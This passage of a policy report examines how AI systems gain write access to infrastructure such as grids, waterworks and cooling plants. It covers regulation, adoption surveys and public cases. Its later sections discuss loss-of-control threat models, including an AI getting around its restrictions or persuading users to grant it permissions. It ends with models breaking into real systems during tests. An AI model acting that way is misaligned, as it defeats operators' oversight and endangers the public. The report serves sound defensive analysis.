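This arrangement suits an AI that only reads data or gives advice, but one that acts also needs a return channel for its commands, and the guidance contains much less about how to build a safe one. Its worked example of monitoring is a maintenance system with read-only access. Read strictly, the guidance would rule out a service like BrainBox AI's, which sends commands from the cloud to thousands of buildings every few minutes.

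For AI that does take part in control, the agencies want a fallback to ordinary automation or manual operation. Owners should decide in advance what level of poor performance triggers the fallback, and their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff also need to keep their manual skills and check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or what they can see and hear themselves.

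The document's firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means only protecting people and property from the physical process. A language model that chose between 7 and 8 °C for the chilled water would fall under the general advice on active control, but one that decided whether the compressor could keep running close to freezing would be making a safety decision.

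Some of the less prominent recommendations would solve problems that have already occurred. Owners should keep an inventory of their AI components and log their inputs and outputs. The logs should identify the AI separately from any person or ordinary machine, so that an agent's changes are no longer recorded as the work of the engineer whose computer it was using. Contracts should require a supplier to disclose the AI features in its products and to warn customers if it finds that the AI can take inappropriate action. The operator should control whether those features are on.

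The document creates no legal duty, and its disclaimer describes every action under it as voluntary. It can still have an effect if insurers, regulators or customers adopt it as their standard.

### The European Union's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, imposes duties on those who supply or use high-risk AI systems. One high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, build them to keep logs, and design them so that people can oversee them and stop them in a safe state. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

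These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but less than a month before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. It did so mainly because the technical standards were late. Suppliers who follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the matching part of the law, and without standards each would have to work out compliance alone. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

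It is also uncertain how much AI control the category will cover. Under the Act as amended in 2026, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the amending regulation, software meant solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation does not have a safety purpose.

A supplier in the EU could describe software that doses coagulant, like that at K-water's plant in Hwaseong, as a way to save chemicals, which is optimisation. But if the software failed and got the dose badly wrong, it might endanger the people who drink the water, so it could still qualify as a safety component. An explanatory passage in the original Act suggests otherwise. It describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function, and gives the monitoring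 of water pressure as an example. A treatment plant can't function without dosing. On that reading, the Act would cover an AI that monitors for dangerous pressure but might not cover the AI that runs the pumps. The definition itself carries more legal weight than the explanatory passage, but regulators or courts will have to settle the question.

AI systems in service before December 2027 will be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a company that installed its first pump controller in November 2027 could still sell identical ones in 2029 without meeting the requirements. The exemption is harder to apply to learned controllers, because their suppliers retrain them, and someone will have to decide when retraining counts as a significant design change.

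Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change. This deadline could apply to many municipal waterworks, possibly including the plants in Rennes where Purecontrol's software sets the aeration. A private operator with the same software could stay exempt as long as the design stayed the same.

### New York's inventory

New York, by contrast, started by asking its utilities what AI they use. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Its order requires each utility to file "a complete inventory" of its AI uses and disclose its policies for governing them, according to the fuller text in a Utility Dive collection. The commission will then compare those policies with commonly accepted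 frameworks for managing AI.

The commission said it issued the order because the extent of AI in the utilities' operations "remains unclear". The commission has legal powers over these companies and deals with them regularly. If it doesn't know what AI they run, surveys and press releases are unlikely to give outsiders a complete picture.

New York utilities must report their AI use twice a year and name the type of model behind each use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, by about mid-November. National Grid, one of the state's largest utilities, said it would provide the inventory of its AI uses.

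The examples the utilities and the commission have made public so far involve little or no write access. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and early warning of equipment faults. The New York Power Authority analyses drone images to find vegetation that needs managing. National Grid has a system that helps free up connection capacity for large customers.

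The type of model would help separate language models from older methods, but it would not show the level of access. An inventory could list both a model that forecasts demand and one that operates a valve as "machine learning". None of the published accounts mentions a question about whether the AI can change equipment or whether anyone approves the change.

The commission's definition of AI could also distort the inventory. It covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. CISA and its partners use the same definition and count the ladder logic in PLCs as AI. A utility that agreed with them might list thousands of ordinary controllers, while another with identical equipment listed only a chatbot and a demand forecast.

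### Montana's right to compute

Under Montana's Right to Compute Act of April 2025, whoever deployed an AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical facility must write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan that the owner has already prepared under federal rules meets this requirement.

That is a light duty. The owner writes the policy after deploying the system, when the AI may already be in control. The bill as introduced also required the owner to be able to shut the AI down, but the enacted text appears to keep only the policy requirement. A sensible policy would include a way to shut the system down, and NIST's framework encourages one, but the owner decides whether to include it.

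The act's main purpose, however, is to protect people's and companies' use of computing from state restrictions, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. Restrictions on AI control of a waterworks would probably meet that test, but a Montana agency that wanted to impose stricter conditions on AI would first have to justify them.

### Grid reliability standards

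The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States. They apply to AI, mostly unintentionally, because they set requirements for control rooms, networks and records regardless of the software used.

Several of these standards still affect write access. Grid operators must put certified people in the positions that keep the system reliable. Owners of the more important sites must be able to cut off a supplier's remote connection, and doing so would also disconnect an AI that worked through it. Companies must report major disturbances whatever the cause, so the authorities would learn of a large power cut caused by an AI, although the report might not identify the AI as the cause. The standards generally cover only the high-voltage grid, which leaves out household batteries, small local networks and most data centres.

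A newer standard, CIP-015-1, requires utilities to monitor activity inside their control networks by October 2028. Many utilities plan to use AI to sort the resulting alerts. Eric Swidey, whose company sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, argued in an opinion article that this will cause them problems in audits. In his example, the monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, and an AI tool passes 500 of them to analysts. Years later, an auditor may ask why the tool dismissed one of the other 9,500. By then the supplier may have retrained the model several times, and nobody can reconstruct the reason.

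Swidey wants each decision recorded as the AI makes it, challenged by a separate system, and stored so that nobody can alter it. He has a commercial interest in this proposal, and his case concerns software that reads network traffic and controls nothing. But decisions would be at least as hard to explain for AI that operates equipment. A record that a controller changed a setpoint at 3 a.m. doesn't show why, and an explanation that the supplier generates afterwards may not match the calculation that produced the change.

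### China's targets

Chinese policy concentrates on getting AI into the energy system. An energy plan from September 2025 sets out the planning agency's target of at least five specialised large models by 2027, covering the grid, power generation and other fields. It also calls for at least ten demonstration projects and about a hundred typical applications. Dialogue Earth notes that the government's annual work report has mentioned AI three years running, in increasingly concrete terms.

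Dialogue Earth's account of these plans mentions no rule that a person must have the final say over dispatch. The restraint it describes is the gap in liability law that Gao Hongchao pointed out. That gap is a weak safeguard, because it did not stop the pilot in Xinchang and would close if lawmakers specified who is liable for an AI's mistakes. Lawmakers may or may not require human authority at the same time.

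### Disclosure, oversight, off switches and failures

The table compares the regimes on four questions. "No" means that published accounts of the rule show no such duty, though other laws may still impose one.

| Regime | Must the owner disclose AI control? | Must a person be in the loop? | Must someone be able to switch it off? | Must anyone report failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agencies' guidance (voluntary) | No, but the owner should keep an inventory | Advised for active control | Advised, with a fallback | Voluntary sharing of AI security incidents |
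| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | The supplier registers the system with national authorities | People must oversee it but need not approve each action | Yes | Yes, if serious |
| New York order (in force) | Yes, as part of a full inventory | No | No | No |
| Montana law (in force) | No | No | Left to the owner's policy | No |
| US grid standards (in force) | No | Certified operators in control rooms | Only for suppliers' remote connections, at some sites | Yes for major disturbances, whatever the cause |
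| China's energy plan (targets) | No | No | No | No |

No binding rule in the table requires a person to approve each action, so an AI that acts within limits can be lawful under every one. The EU's human oversight requirement suits such an AI well, since it consists of watching the system and being able to stop it.

EU rules will require AI suppliers to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI caused an outage in the EU like the one in Lviv, where the heating came back after almost two days, the supplier might argue that the disruption was reversible. It would still have to report any death or serious harm to health.

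Driverless cars need permission in advance. Waymo, for example, needed a permit from California before its cars could use the state's freeways, and the state could withdraw it. None of the rules in the table requires a comparable permit for AI, so a utility does not need one to let a learned controller run its pumps. A regulator worried about the controller would have to rely on its general powers, and would first have to find out that the utility was using AI.

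### Whether conditions slow useful automation

Critics argue that the burden of such rules outweighs the protection they provide. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed the burden without removing it. The European Union conceded part of the point in the amending regulation, which describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected.

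In infrastructure, the objection is strongest against a rule that people must approve every action. Staff at the federal building in Newark could not keep up with their software's alerts, and Swissgrid's operators hardly used their tool while it only gave advice. Mandatory approval would have removed much of the benefit of automation in both cases, and tired staff might have approved everything without looking.

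The other conditions don't slow the equipment. Telling a regulator about the software doesn't change how a pump runs, and an off switch doesn't reduce efficiency until someone uses it. Google, Yokogawa and BrainBox AI all built in a way to hand control back without any law requiring it. Unclear rules can also hold automation back, as Gao's account of liability in Chinese dispatch suggests.

Paperwork burdens small utilities most. A company the size of National Grid can compile an inventory twice a year, but a town waterworks with three employees may not know which of its suppliers' products contain AI. The nine agencies suggest that owners use their contracts to require suppliers to disclose this. That would shift the work to the suppliers, which already have the information and can spread the cost over hundreds of customers.

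## How fast access is growing, and how well that can be measured

New York's regulator doesn't know how much AI the state's utilities use, so probably nobody knows how much of the world's infrastructure AI has write access to. The published evidence consists of surveys, suppliers' customer counts and individual cases. It shows that write access has reached one sector after another since 2018, but it doesn't give a growth rate.

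### What an ideal measure would show

An ideal measure would show, for each year, the share of each essential service where AI has each level of access. In a hypothetical country, for example, AI might act within limits at plants supplying 10% of the drinking water, advise at plants supplying 20%, and only read data at the rest. Comparing these shares from one year to the next would show how fast access is growing.

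The share of companies that give AI write access is a poor substitute for the share of people those companies serve. Suppose one water utility serves 5 million people, 99 others serve 10,000 each, and only the large one lets AI set chemical doses. Then 1% of the utilities use AI this way, but that one utility serves 83% of the people.

Swissgrid has published a figure close to the ideal for one small part of one service. Its Optimizer accounts for 96% of balancing energy activations. Even this share depends on whether it counts orders or power. If the software placed 96 of 100 orders at 50 MW each and staff placed the other four at 500 MW each, the software would have ordered only 71% of the power.

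Nobody publishes figures on how fast AI agents are gaining write access across a whole sector, partly because many infrastructure owners don't know what their own AI can do. Netwrix, which sells identity security software, surveyed 2,317 security professionals at 1,889 organisations in 60 industries. Utility Dive reports that 41% of the organisations let AI agents use sensitive data and perform vital tasks, but about three quarters were not fully overseeing what their AI accounts did. The survey was mostly about office systems, where records of who has access are usually better than in an old waterworks.

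Owners who do know the level of access may prefer not to disclose it. Santee Cooper, for example, declined to tell reporters which processes it would automate. The level can also change between counts, because an owner can sometimes remove an approval step in the settings. No regulator is known to collect this information. New York's inventory will record the type of model, which doesn't show the level of access.

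### What the surveys count

Claroty, which sells security products for industrial equipment, hired Sapio Research to survey 2,000 managers in 16 industries and more than 40 countries. According to Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack* (2026), 70% said AI was in use in their operational environments.

The press release doesn't give the wording of the question or specify what the AI could change. A manager at a hospital that uses AI to watch its network for intruders could answer yes, and so could a manager at a refinery that lets AI open valves. The benefits managers reported were also broad, including better decisions (46%) and new business models (37%). All the respondents make or influence technology purchasing decisions, so they may know more about what their company has bought than about what the technology does in the plant.

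A second 2026 survey shows how much adoption figures depend on what counts as adoption. Two security suppliers and a trade publication sponsored the survey, in which Takepoint Research asked industrial companies about AI for OT cybersecurity. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave's *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning it, while 7.9% had deployed it for multiple purposes.

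For every 1,000 respondents, that means:

1. 877 are somewhere between having a plan and having a working system.
2. 79 have deployed AI for several security tasks. The other 798 include companies with a single working use, but also those that are still testing or have only a plan.
3. An unknown number, possibly none, have AI that can change a physical process. Security AI mostly reads network traffic and raises alerts. Some products can also block traffic, which might stop a command from reaching a pump, but that is a long way from choosing the pump's speed.

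The survey can't supply the last number because it was about security. A company that uses AI to dose chlorine but not in its security team would count as a non-user.

A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, has a similar problem with categories. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a third of the nearly 700 practitioners surveyed were deploying "AI or automation tools" to cope with staff shortages. Because the question combined AI with automation, an ordinary script would also count. The most common investment was in detecting threats and anomalies, which requires only read access.

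*AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), a separate SANS survey sponsored by the security supplier OPSWAT, comes closer to measuring write access. Its announcement promised data on the risk from cloud-connected AI with "write-back access to control systems". How worried people are about such systems doesn't show how many exist, but the survey at least distinguishes write access from monitoring.

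In April 2026, Deloitte surveyed 60 executives from American investor-owned electric utilities. The utilities' most mature uses of AI were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages. All of these can work at the read or advise level, although software that manages outages could in principle operate switches. T&D World's *Deloitte*, a news article on the same survey, describes the respondents as coming from 60 utilities. If some of the executives work for the same company, the sample covers fewer.

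The choice of respondents can matter as much as the question. SANS also asked a smaller group of security chiefs whether their plants would keep running if intruders took over the office network. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that everyone who answered said yes, 62% of them by relying temporarily on manual controls. Among the practitioners, only 15% were sure their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. The two questions differed, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with Claroty's 70%, because that figure also comes from managers.

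### The first public cases

Individual cases show less about how many systems have write access but more about how much authority those systems have. The table gives the earliest well-documented public case at each level of authority. For learned systems that act within limits, it gives one for each sector, because most of the change has happened at that level.

| Level | Kind of AI | Sector | Year | Case |
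|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Learned | Drinking water | 2023 | Software at a working treatment plant only made predictions |
| Read | Language model | Electricity | 2025 | Agents on trial at California's grid operator flagged discrepancies in outage requests |
| Advise | Learned | Data-centre cooling | 2016 | Google's staff carried out the software's recommendations |
| Advise | Language model | Electricity | 2026 | The Californian agents, now in production, made recommendations to reviewers |
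| Act on approval | Learned | None known | | |
| Act on approval | Language model | None known | | Siemens' agent drafts control programs, but engineers load them |
| Act within limits | Learned | Data-centre cooling | 2018 | Google announced automatic control |
| Act within limits | Learned | Road transport | 2020 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public |
| Act within limits | Learned | Chemicals | 2022 | Yokogawa's controller set two valves in Yokkaichi |
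| Act within limits | Learned | Drinking water | 2022 | K-water's plant in Hwaseong began operating with AI that sets chemical doses |
| Act within limits | Learned | Natural gas | 2025 | Several controllers ran acid gas removal at Fadhili |
| Act within limits | Learned forecast, conventional optimiser | Electricity | 2025 | Swissgrid's Optimizer began ordering balancing energy |
| Act within limits (limits unpublished) | Learned | Electricity | 2026 | Xinchang's dispatch system ordered hydropower units to stop |
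| Act within limits | Language model | Research plant | 2026 | Agents changed setpoints on an air-handling system in Korea |
| Act freely | Either | None known in service | | Agents wrote to real controllers only in laboratory attack tests |

For learned controllers, the earliest public "read" case is from 2023, five years after Google announced automatic control. The cases appear in that order because software that only reads data seldom attracts attention, so people publish less about it. At every level, the first actual case therefore came before the earliest public one, by an unknown amount.

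The rows for acting on approval may be empty for a similar reason. A company that has connected the model to the equipment might use an approval button for a few weeks of testing and never mention it. Yokogawa's operators similarly typed in the controller's proposed valve settings before it took over, but that counts as advice because people entered the values.

Learned systems have moved into a new sector every year or two since 2018. For language-model agents, the only documented authority to act is on a research plant. BrainBox AI advertises an assistant that can change setpoints, but there is no documented case of it doing so.

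### From advice to automatic action

Two projects have dates for both recommendations and automatic control. Google's software gave recommendations in 2016, and its graph of automatic control begins in September 2017. The interval was between 9 and 20 months, depending on the month in which the recommendations began. The public announcement of automatic control came almost a year later, so anyone who relied on announcements would have measured about two years.

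Swissgrid's Optimizer went live as an advisory tool in May 2024 and switched to automatic control between January and May 2025, 8 to 12 months later.

The measured intervals between advising and acting make the typical wait look shorter than it is, because they leave out projects that never make the change. They therefore don't show that advisory systems usually start to act within a year or two. In Newark, the staff of the federal building switched off their software's demand alerts after about 90 days. California's outage agents were still only advising in the summer of 2026, a year after their pilot, and may never start to act. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that the wait has lasted at least a year but its full length is unknown.

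The two intervals show that the change can be quick once an owner wants it. In both projects the forecasting model already existed, and the owner needed to connect it to the equipment or the market, set limits and arrange a fallback. A control room could therefore go from its first advisory system to its first automatic one without years of warning.

### Why public cases don't give a rate

Calculating a rate requires knowing how many sites could have adopted AI control and how many did. Publicity reveals only some of the sites that adopted it, and not how many could have. Suppliers announce successes, but they have little reason to publicise failures like the one at the Las Vegas courthouse or withdrawals like that of Amazon's Blue Jay.

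The number of public cases can also grow faster or slower than the actual number, because the share that becomes public can change. Suppose public cases rose from three in one year to 12 a few years later. If companies publicised a tenth of their projects in the first year and a fifth in the later one, because AI had become good advertising, the actual number only doubled, from 30 to 60. If companies had instead become more secretive after a wave of attacks, the actual number would have grown more than fourfold.

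Suppliers' totals avoid some of these problems but have others. BrainBox AI's count of 15,000 buildings is undated, so it can't show growth. Paid licences for Siemens' engineering agent tripled, which shows that more people can draft programs with it, but not how many plants run them.

Even a supplier's figures for a single system can be hard to reconcile. The head of the company that supplies California's outage agents writes in Power Magazine's *Utilities Aren’t Afraid of AI, They’re Afraid of Bad AI* that the agents cut daily processing from six hours to 30 minutes. His colleague Khuhro reported that they take under eight minutes for a review that takes analysts about 40 hours. The two sets of figures may cover different parts of the job or different versions of the software.

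### What speeds adoption up

A shortage of experienced staff is one reason access is growing. Zorz reports that 68% of the practitioners SANS surveyed said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk. A utility that can't replace a retiring operator has a reason to let software do part of the work. But it also has fewer people who can check the software, and the veterans are often the only ones who could explain to the software's developers how the plant behaves.

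Demand for electricity is rising, and new lines and power stations take years to build, so utilities are looking for ways to carry more power on their existing equipment. E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators* cites a projection that US utilities will spend $1 trillion on their networks over the next decade, and reports on a House committee hearing about bills to encourage the use of AI on the grid. Much of this technology helps planners and does not operate grid equipment.

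The rush to connect data centres to the grid may do more to expand AI's write access. In a British test, Emerald AI's software cut the power use of an AI workload by over a third in less than a minute, according to Utility Dive. Nobody could approve each adjustment in that time, so a data centre that offers such fast cuts to connect sooner has to let software make them. In return for a faster connection, Silicon Valley Power, a utility that serves 58 data centres, insists on full control of the breaker that can disconnect the data centre. The breaker would still work if the software failed, though an abrupt disconnection can damage computers and disturb the grid.

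Utilities also have a financial incentive to become more efficient. Josh Wong, whose company ThinkLabs sells AI to grid planners, said at a conference that a dollar saved in running costs typically lets a utility spend six to eight dollars on equipment, Latitude Media reported. Regulators set prices so that customers repay an investment gradually, with a return for the investors. If that costs customers 12 to 17 cents a year for each dollar invested, saving one dollar a year pays for about six to eight dollars of new equipment without raising bills. American utilities earn their profit mainly on such investments, so they gain more from efficiency than the saving alone.

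Better models help some kinds of AI more than others. A learned controller for a chiller plant was good enough in 2018, and it most needed reliable sensors and an owner's permission. Language-model agents have more to gain, because their mistakes are a main reason for keeping them away from equipment. But *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, reports that about 70 utility and technology specialists at a private meeting emphasised that the model alone rarely holds a project back. They more often blamed data scattered across old systems.

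### What slows it down

In 2020, the outage records of Avangrid, a utility in the north-eastern United States, were spread over three systems, with most of the data in spreadsheets and small desktop databases. Staff had to compile answers to basic questions about reliability by hand. Latitude Media reports that very few utilities had moved from limited AI trials to full deployment.

Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities are also held back from wider use of AI by outputs that vary in quality and that nobody can explain or audit. One expert told her that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

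This is a bigger obstacle for an agent than for a controller with one output. If a learned controller sets the chilled water to 8 °C, an engineer can see the value, the permitted range and the effect on the electricity bill without knowing how the software chose it. If an agent reads 40 documents before recommending a switching sequence, the engineer has much more to reconstruct. The obstacle may therefore slow both kinds of AI and widen the gap between them.

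Without records of why its software acted, a utility will struggle to prove to a regulator or a court that it was careful, or that the supplier was at fault. According to Gao Hongchao, most AI in Chinese dispatch centres is already limited to an advisory role because it is unsettled who is responsible for its mistakes.

Disappointing returns also slow adoption. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide for grid operators, cites data from across the economy in which 95% of organisations saw little or no measurable return on AI. The figure covers far more than control systems, whose owners can often measure the saving with a meter, so it is weak evidence about whether a pump controller pays for itself. It may still make a utility's board more cautious about any use of AI.

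None of these obstacles is permanent. A company can clean up its data in a few years, and software can log its inputs and decisions from the start. People have forecast how quickly utilities will do this, but the forecasts are guesses.

### Two forecasts

In January 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of power companies and utilities would deploy "AI-driven operators" in their control rooms by 2027. The evidence in its announcement is a survey in which 94% of the sector's chief information officers planned to increase AI spending in 2025, by an average of 38.3%.

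Spending plans are weak support for this prediction. The money could go to customer service or billing, and chief information officers often have no authority over the control room. The growth is also too slow to produce 40% from almost nothing. Spending that rose by 38.3% in each of the three years from 2025 to 2027 would end up about 2.6 times as high. Deployment growing at the same pace would have had to start at about 15% to reach 40%, and Gartner's announcement gives no starting figure. Deployment could grow faster than spending, for example if software became cheaper, but that would be a separate assumption.

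Gartner also doesn't define an AI-driven operator. If the term includes assistants that search manuals and suggest corrections, 40% is plausible, because suppliers such as Emerson already sell them. If it means software that acts without approval, the forecast looks much too high, since as recently as April 2026 Swissgrid described itself as the first European transmission operator with a system like its autopilot. Without a definition, Gartner could say in 2027 that its forecast was right, whatever had happened to write access.

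In its second forecast, Gartner (2026) expects misconfigured AI to shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. No such case was known as of December 2026. The outcome will be weak evidence of how fast access is growing, because one badly configured system would be enough to fulfil the forecast even if AI control remained rare, and widespread AI control could run for years without such an accident. It may also be hard to tell whether the forecast has come true, since a wrong setting that an agent enters through an engineer's account would look like the engineer's mistake.

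## Which access paths matter most if control of an AI is lost

The danger from AI systems with write access depends partly on whether people could take that access back, so a complete count of these systems would not be enough to assess it.

Learned controllers have most of the documented write access, but people are unlikely to lose control of them. A program whose only output is a valve position can fail badly, but it can't make plans, hide what it is doing or resist shutdown. General-purpose models have done some of these things in tests, but they have almost no direct write access to infrastructure. The main concern is therefore how a general-purpose model might come to use access that narrower software or an engineer already has.

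### Degrees of lost control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response framework on the distinction between those two outcomes. If control can still be regained, responders at a plant might disconnect the AI and run the equipment by hand.

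Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, drew finer distinctions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Two of the 12 involved disruption of critical infrastructure. The researchers distinguish three degrees:

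- A deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Its upper boundary is about $1.4 billion in damage, which they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as human extinction would be.

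The study was meant to measure severity separately from persistence, which is how hard the harm is to stop. But it used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so its graph can't show harm that is severe but easy to stop. This matters for infrastructure because an off switch may not change how bad a fault is at first but can determine how long it lasts.

### Whether AI lacks the access to do great harm

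Google, Swissgrid and Rennes Métropole deliberately gave software access to physical infrastructure, so the software didn't need any skill at obtaining it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), by contrast, lists "gaining access to real-world systems" among the things AI would have to get much better at before it could cause such a disaster.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for loss of control: the AI has sufficient capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has or can gain the opportunity to cause harm. The third condition is about access, and it depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (energy grids are one of the report's examples), what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what its permissions allow.

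The report concluded that AI systems did not yet have the necessary capabilities, partly because agents reliably failed at longer tasks. That reason is already weaker, because in the tests described below, Claude models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time and broke into real systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, also judged current capabilities insufficient, but it and Axios both cite the February report for this, so the three documents provide only one independent assessment.

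In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. After examining nuclear war, disease and climate change, they decided that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not impossible. They concluded that an AI could succeed only if it had extinction as its objective, gained control of the key physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and could carry on without people.

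This finding is sometimes reassuring for the wrong reason, because the RAND report considered only human extinction and would not have counted a catastrophe that killed millions. According to The Sociable, the same report found that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. A separate RAND exercise assumed that AI already controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies, so it is useful for planning a response but is not evidence that AI is likely to get such control.

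In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against the idea that more capable AI will inevitably take control. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what its tools and position let it change. They expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control. They list many ways to keep control, such as auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers and fail-safes.

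Their argument allows for AI in infrastructure. Google's cooling system, with its narrow limits and automatic return to a neutral state, is roughly what they would predict. The two sides disagree about whether such limits will last. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay about the debate, describes the opposing view that the pursuit of profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will quickly overcome the obstacles to AI's spread.

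Stix and colleagues also doubt that limits will last. They expect economic and strategic pressure to keep increasing AI's access until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could obtain, everything it needs to cause loss of control. People might create this state by handing over access, or an AI might do so by getting around its restrictions. Then either misalignment (the AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend) or an ordinary malfunction could set off a disaster. The researchers think this would eventually happen in most cases, although layers of safeguards might hold it off.

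The first part of this argument fits what has happened with learned controllers. Owners have moved from advice to automatic control when they saw a saving, in Swissgrid's case within a year. The second part is weaker because "eventually" can be a very long time. A 1% yearly chance of disaster would compound to about 63% over a century, but to only about 10% if safeguards cut the yearly chance to 0.1%. Both risks approach certainty over a long enough period, but they would justify very different policies today.

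### Five access paths

The table compares the main ways an AI's output can change infrastructure. A particular plant may be much better or worse protected than its row suggests.

| Access path | Breadth | Speed | Protection independent of the AI | Can the owner notice and revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority an owner grants | Usually one site or service | Seconds to minutes | Enforced limits and interlocks | Usually, if the old controls still work |
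| A vendor platform that runs many sites | Up to thousands of sites | Minutes | Interlocks and local overrides, but other checks may belong to the vendor | At one site, yes; across all of them, mainly through the vendor |
| Authorship of control programs | Every site that uses the program | Nothing until someone loads it, then immediate | Separate interlocks, and any tests the AI did not write | Often not until the fault shows itself |
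| People who follow AI advice | Wherever staff rely on an assistant | As fast as people act | People's own judgement, and the limits on their accounts | Easy to stop using, but bad advice is hard to recognise |
| Access taken without permission | Unknown | Hours or days in tests | Logins, separate networks, interlocks and manual control | Only after someone discovers it |

Authority that an owner grants openly is the easiest to manage, because the owner knows the AI is there, has usually set limits and can often return to the previous controls. The matching precaution is least privilege, an established rule in computer security that a system gets only the permissions its task requires. Stix and colleagues apply this rule to AI and distinguish permissions from affordances, the channels through which an AI can affect anything. In the chilled-water plant, the connection to the controller is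 an affordance, and authorisation to write values from 6 to 9 °C is a permission. Removing the connection is the stronger measure, because a permission may be only a setting that someone can change back.

Vendor platforms are the broadest access path already in use. BrainBox AI's software reportedly runs heating and cooling in more than 15,000 buildings. Interlocks protect the equipment in each building, but an owner who notices something odd can't easily tell whether it is also happening elsewhere. In a paper on robots and advanced AI, RAND raises a similar concern about large numbers of machines that could be misused after a single software update.

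Central control also lets a vendor correct problems faster, as when Waymo took all its cars off the freeways, but only while the vendor controls its own software. Owners need a way to disconnect that doesn't go through the vendor, and US grid standards already require one for suppliers' remote connections at the more important sites. Disconnecting is safe only if the site can run without the vendor.

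Writing control programs is a slower access path, but it can have deeper effects because the AI may also draft the operating limits. A bad line of code may be in several plants by the time engineers discover it.

Formal verification, one of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor list, could help here by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, for example that it never sends a chilled-water setpoint outside 6 to 9 °C. The proof holds even if the AI that wrote the program was careless or deceptive. But it covers only the properties that people thought to specify, so it could miss the absent flow sensor in the standby-pump example.

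When an AI only gives advice, a person can refuse it, but that protection weakens as staff come to rely on the AI. The nine agencies' advice to keep up manual skills and cross-check the AI's output addresses this risk. Stix and colleagues also warn that, in the longer term, advanced AI could persuade poorly informed users to give it more permissions. An advisory system could then gain write access without breaking in.

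Of these four paths, vendor platforms could spread a failure the furthest, while a failure in an AI that writes control programs could remove the most protections. The nine agencies mainly recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop. This best fits openly granted authority, although owners can already do the most about that path. The paths can also combine. If a vendor has a language model write the software for its platform, a failure could both spread widely and remove many protections. Swissgrid's job advertisement suggests that companies running critical systems already want engineers who work with such models.

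### Models that entered real systems during tests

The fifth path is access taken without permission. It was the most speculative path for an AI acting without a human intruder until the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had entered real systems during security tests.

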